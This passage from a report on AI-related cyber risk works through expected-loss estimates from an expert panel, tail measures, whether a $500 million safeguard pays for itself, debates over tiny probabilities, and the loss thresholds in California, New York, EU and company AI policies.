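The capability raises the chance of a loss of at least $1 billion from 4% to 10%, a change people might notice within a decade or two. But almost two-thirds of the increase in expected loss comes from the top bin, where the probability rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

The second table repeats the calculation with a different pooling rule and with a lower cap on the top bin. The lower cap might suit a survey that counts only lost output.

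| Pooling rule | Cap on the top bin | Baseline | AI uplift | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | $10 trillion | $2.27 billion | $3.05 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Mean of probabilities | $5 trillion | $1.84 billion | $2.34 billion | $4.18 billion |
| Median of exceedance probabilities | $10 trillion | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion | $2.06 billion |
| Median of exceedance probabilities | $5 trillion | $0.89 billion | $0.89 billion | $1.78 billion |

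The capability at least doubles the expected loss in every row, so that finding is fairly robust. The dollar totals are much less robust, and they depend more on the pooling rule than on the cap.

The report should also give each expert's own total. With the AI capability and the $10 trillion cap, the totals are $0.29 billion, $0.93 billion, $2.06 billion, $5.57 billion and $17.7 billion. The highest is about sixty times the lowest and accounts for two-thirds of the mean.

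Publishing the calculations behind an estimate lets readers change assumptions they disagree with. Halstead and Righetti released the data and code for their worm model. They chose the range for damage per attack, $1 billion to $150 billion, themselves instead of asking respondents. Anyone who thinks the upper figure is too low can raise it and rerun the model. Halstead and Righetti also reran the model with a different distribution for the uncertain inputs, which typically changed the median expected damage by less than 20%.

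### Tail value at risk

Tail value at risk is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1%. It equals those years' contribution to the expected loss divided by their share of all years.

With the AI capability, the panel's worst 1% of years are those with losses above about $42 billion. These years contribute $4.78 billion to the expected loss, or 90% of it. Their average loss, the tail value at risk, is therefore $478 billion.

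A capped mean does nearly the opposite, by counting every loss above a chosen limit as equal to that limit. Unlike the caps in the previous table, this limit doesn't imply that larger losses are impossible.

| Measure | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.27 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Mean with losses capped at $100 billion | $0.63 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Tail value at risk, worst 1% of years | $215 billion | $478 billion |

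The capped mean suits an insurer because insurance policies limit what the insurer pays. If a group of insurers covered all these losses up to $100 billion a year, it would expect to pay $1.34 billion a year in claims and would have to charge at least that much. To judge how much capital to hold, it would also need the tail value at risk for its own payments, which is about $80 billion.

A regulator has more reason to use the full mean, since somebody bears the losses above the insurers' limits. It can use the tail value at risk as a rough guide to the size of emergency to plan for. But that figure is no more reliable than the mean, because about two-thirds of it comes from the top bin. Doubling the top bin's probability would raise the mean by 59% and the tail value at risk by 65%. The capped mean would rise by only 6%, since it leaves out most of a catastrophe's cost.

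An AI developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know the uplift, measured over a shorter period than a regulator might choose. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting capability thresholds consider costs over roughly the first 6 to 12 months. By then, software companies may have released new products that they checked for flaws with the same AI, which makes the effect on risk harder to predict.

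### A safeguard that costs $500 million a year

A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and reduces the expected annual loss by a fifth pays for itself only if that loss is above $2.5 billion.

The panel's mean with the AI capability is an expected loss of $5.32 billion a year, of which the safeguard would save about $1.06 billion. The safeguard is worth buying only if the estimate includes the top bin, which covers losses above $1 trillion. Without that bin, the expected loss is $2.19 billion and the saving is $438 million, less than the safeguard costs.

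It helps to work out how likely losses in the top bin would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. The lower bins contribute all but $311 million of the $2.5 billion needed, and the average loss in the top bin is $3.91 trillion. Dividing $311 million by $3.91 trillion gives a probability of about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500, a year. The experts then only have to judge whether the probability is higher than that, which is easier than choosing between 0.02% and 0.08%. However, this calculation uses the panel's mean for the lower bins. With the panel's medians, the lower bins contribute less, and the top bin would need a probability of about 0.03%. The median expert gives it 0.02%, so the safeguard would not pay for itself.

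The assumption that the safeguard removes a fifth of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Respondents in the worm survey thought that restrictions on AI models would mostly hinder less skilled attackers and that sophisticated ones could probably get around them. If only sophisticated attackers can cause trillion-dollar losses, the safeguard might remove a fifth of the loss in the lower bins and none in the top one. It would then save $438 million, however likely a catastrophe was. Researchers should therefore ask survey respondents how much a safeguard reduces the probability of each size of loss.

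A restriction on an AI model also can't remove risk that exists without the model. If the safeguard removes a fifth of just the risk the model adds, it saves $610 million with the $10 trillion cap and $467 million with the $5 trillion cap, so the choice of cap can reverse the decision.

The cost is usually easier to estimate. For example, OpenAI expects its new continuous monitoring to need about 20% more computing power relative to the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company can check such a figure against its own bills within months.

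The safeguard may be worth buying even if it doesn't break even, because people often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as Beazley does with its catastrophe bond. A government can spread losses over many taxpayers, so it might be willing to pay less extra. But if it would pay 25% more than the expected saving, the safeguard would be worth buying on the panel's medians.

### Should a tiny probability decide?

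The economist Martin Weitzman reached a much more extreme result in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much consumption a society should give up today to have one more unit in an uncertain future. He showed that under certain assumptions this amount has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The theorem combines two assumptions. The first is that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and in a common economic model its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second is that when people have limited data about a risk, the probability they should give to extreme outcomes falls slowly as those outcomes get worse. Suppose the value of an extra dollar rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls tenfold, and each tenfold fall is ten times less likely than the one before. Each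 step then adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the previous step, so the sum is infinite. If each step were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the sum would be finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The result is no longer infinite if the tail is thinner or if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. He also objected that a society with the preferences the theorem assumes would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of losing all consumption, which no society does.

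Nordhaus is right that the expected loss from attacks on infrastructure is finite, since a country can't lose more than it has. But Weitzman had already pointed out that capping the loss still leaves a problem, because the estimate then depends on the cap. The panel's total is 27% higher with a cap of $10 trillion than with one of $5 trillion, and a thicker tail would widen the gap.

Another response is to ignore probabilities below some level. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He thought such a man would disregard that risk. A cut-off would guard against Pascal's mugging and against tiny probability estimates that depend mostly on the format of the question.

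But a cut-off for individual events is easy to manipulate. If the panel's 0.08% chance of a trillion-dollar loss comes from ten different attacks, each with a probability of 0.008%, all ten fall below Buffon's level and the top bin drops out of the estimate. The choice of period also matters, since a yearly chance of 0.008% becomes about 0.8% over a century.

Applying the cut-off to the worst years as a group avoids the first problem. Ignoring the panel's worst 0.01% of years lowers the expected loss from $5.32 billion to $4.45 billion, and the safeguard still pays for itself. Ignoring the worst 0.1% lowers it to about $2.0 billion, and the safeguard no longer does. The decision changes at a cut-off of roughly 0.06%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer that cut-off to one of 0.05%.

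The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every consistent rule has some unattractive result. They imagine someone who is sure of one more year of life and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10²¹. Avoiding that outcome means refusing a swap that looks just as good as the one before it.

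Infrastructure losses involve far fewer steps, since there are only four tenfold increases between $1 billion and $10 trillion. A yearly chance of 0.08% is also well within the range that people insure against. It therefore seems better to keep the top bin and question where its probability came from than to remove it with a cut-off. It is more reasonable to ignore a probability of one in a billion that is based only on a guess.

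### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Legislators and AI companies have avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a size of loss without giving a probability. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

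New York's law originally had a higher casualty threshold of at least 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures instead. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

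OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the EU's code of practice, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

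The next table applies the dollar thresholds to the panel's losses with the AI capability, reading "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion.

| Rule | Dollar threshold | Yearly chance of a loss that large | Share of the panel's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over $1 billion | 10% | All |
| Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion | 10% | All |
| Preparedness Framework | Hundreds of billions | 0.3% | 80% |
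| EU code of practice | None | – | – |

The higher threshold leaves out 97% of the years with losses above $1 billion but only a fifth of the expected loss. The $10 billion threshold that van der Merwe prefers for grid attacks would cover 94% of the expected loss.

The two state laws cover much less than the table suggests, because they count property damage and the panel's losses are mostly lost output. If courts count only damaged equipment, even the standard blackout in *Business Blackout*, which damages $633 million of generators, would fall short of $1 billion, although deaths and injuries might still bring it under the laws. New York's definition includes intangible property, though not falls in share prices, so courts may take a broader view.

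Both laws also count a cyberattack only if the AI model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that people direct with AI's help would not qualify, however large the loss, and such attacks could account for most of the panel's AI uplift. Neither law defines how likely a loss must be. Both refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", which could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

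The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes risks by type. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists major accidents and threats to critical sectors among its examples, and includes offensive cyber capabilities in the four risks that need particular attention. Companies that sign the code must report an incident within two days if their model has led to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This wording could cover a small but permanent failure and exclude a very expensive blackout that ends after a week.

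When companies decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, they often look at what it can do instead of estimating losses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, puts the Astra model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A company can test for this ability before release, which it can't do for a trillion-dollar loss. But the test result doesn't show whether a $500 million safeguard is worth the money.

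OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks under its governance framework, and considers both when deciding whether to accept a risk. If OpenAI published those estimates for each capability level, outsiders could compare them with surveys. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review, and those reports could include tables like the panel's.

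New York's law gives companies little financial reason to buy the safeguard. The state can fine a large developer only up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. The law may be more useful as a source of data. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly summary of the serious AI incidents it has reviewed. If the summaries include the size of the losses, analysts could use them to check the estimates in the lower bins.
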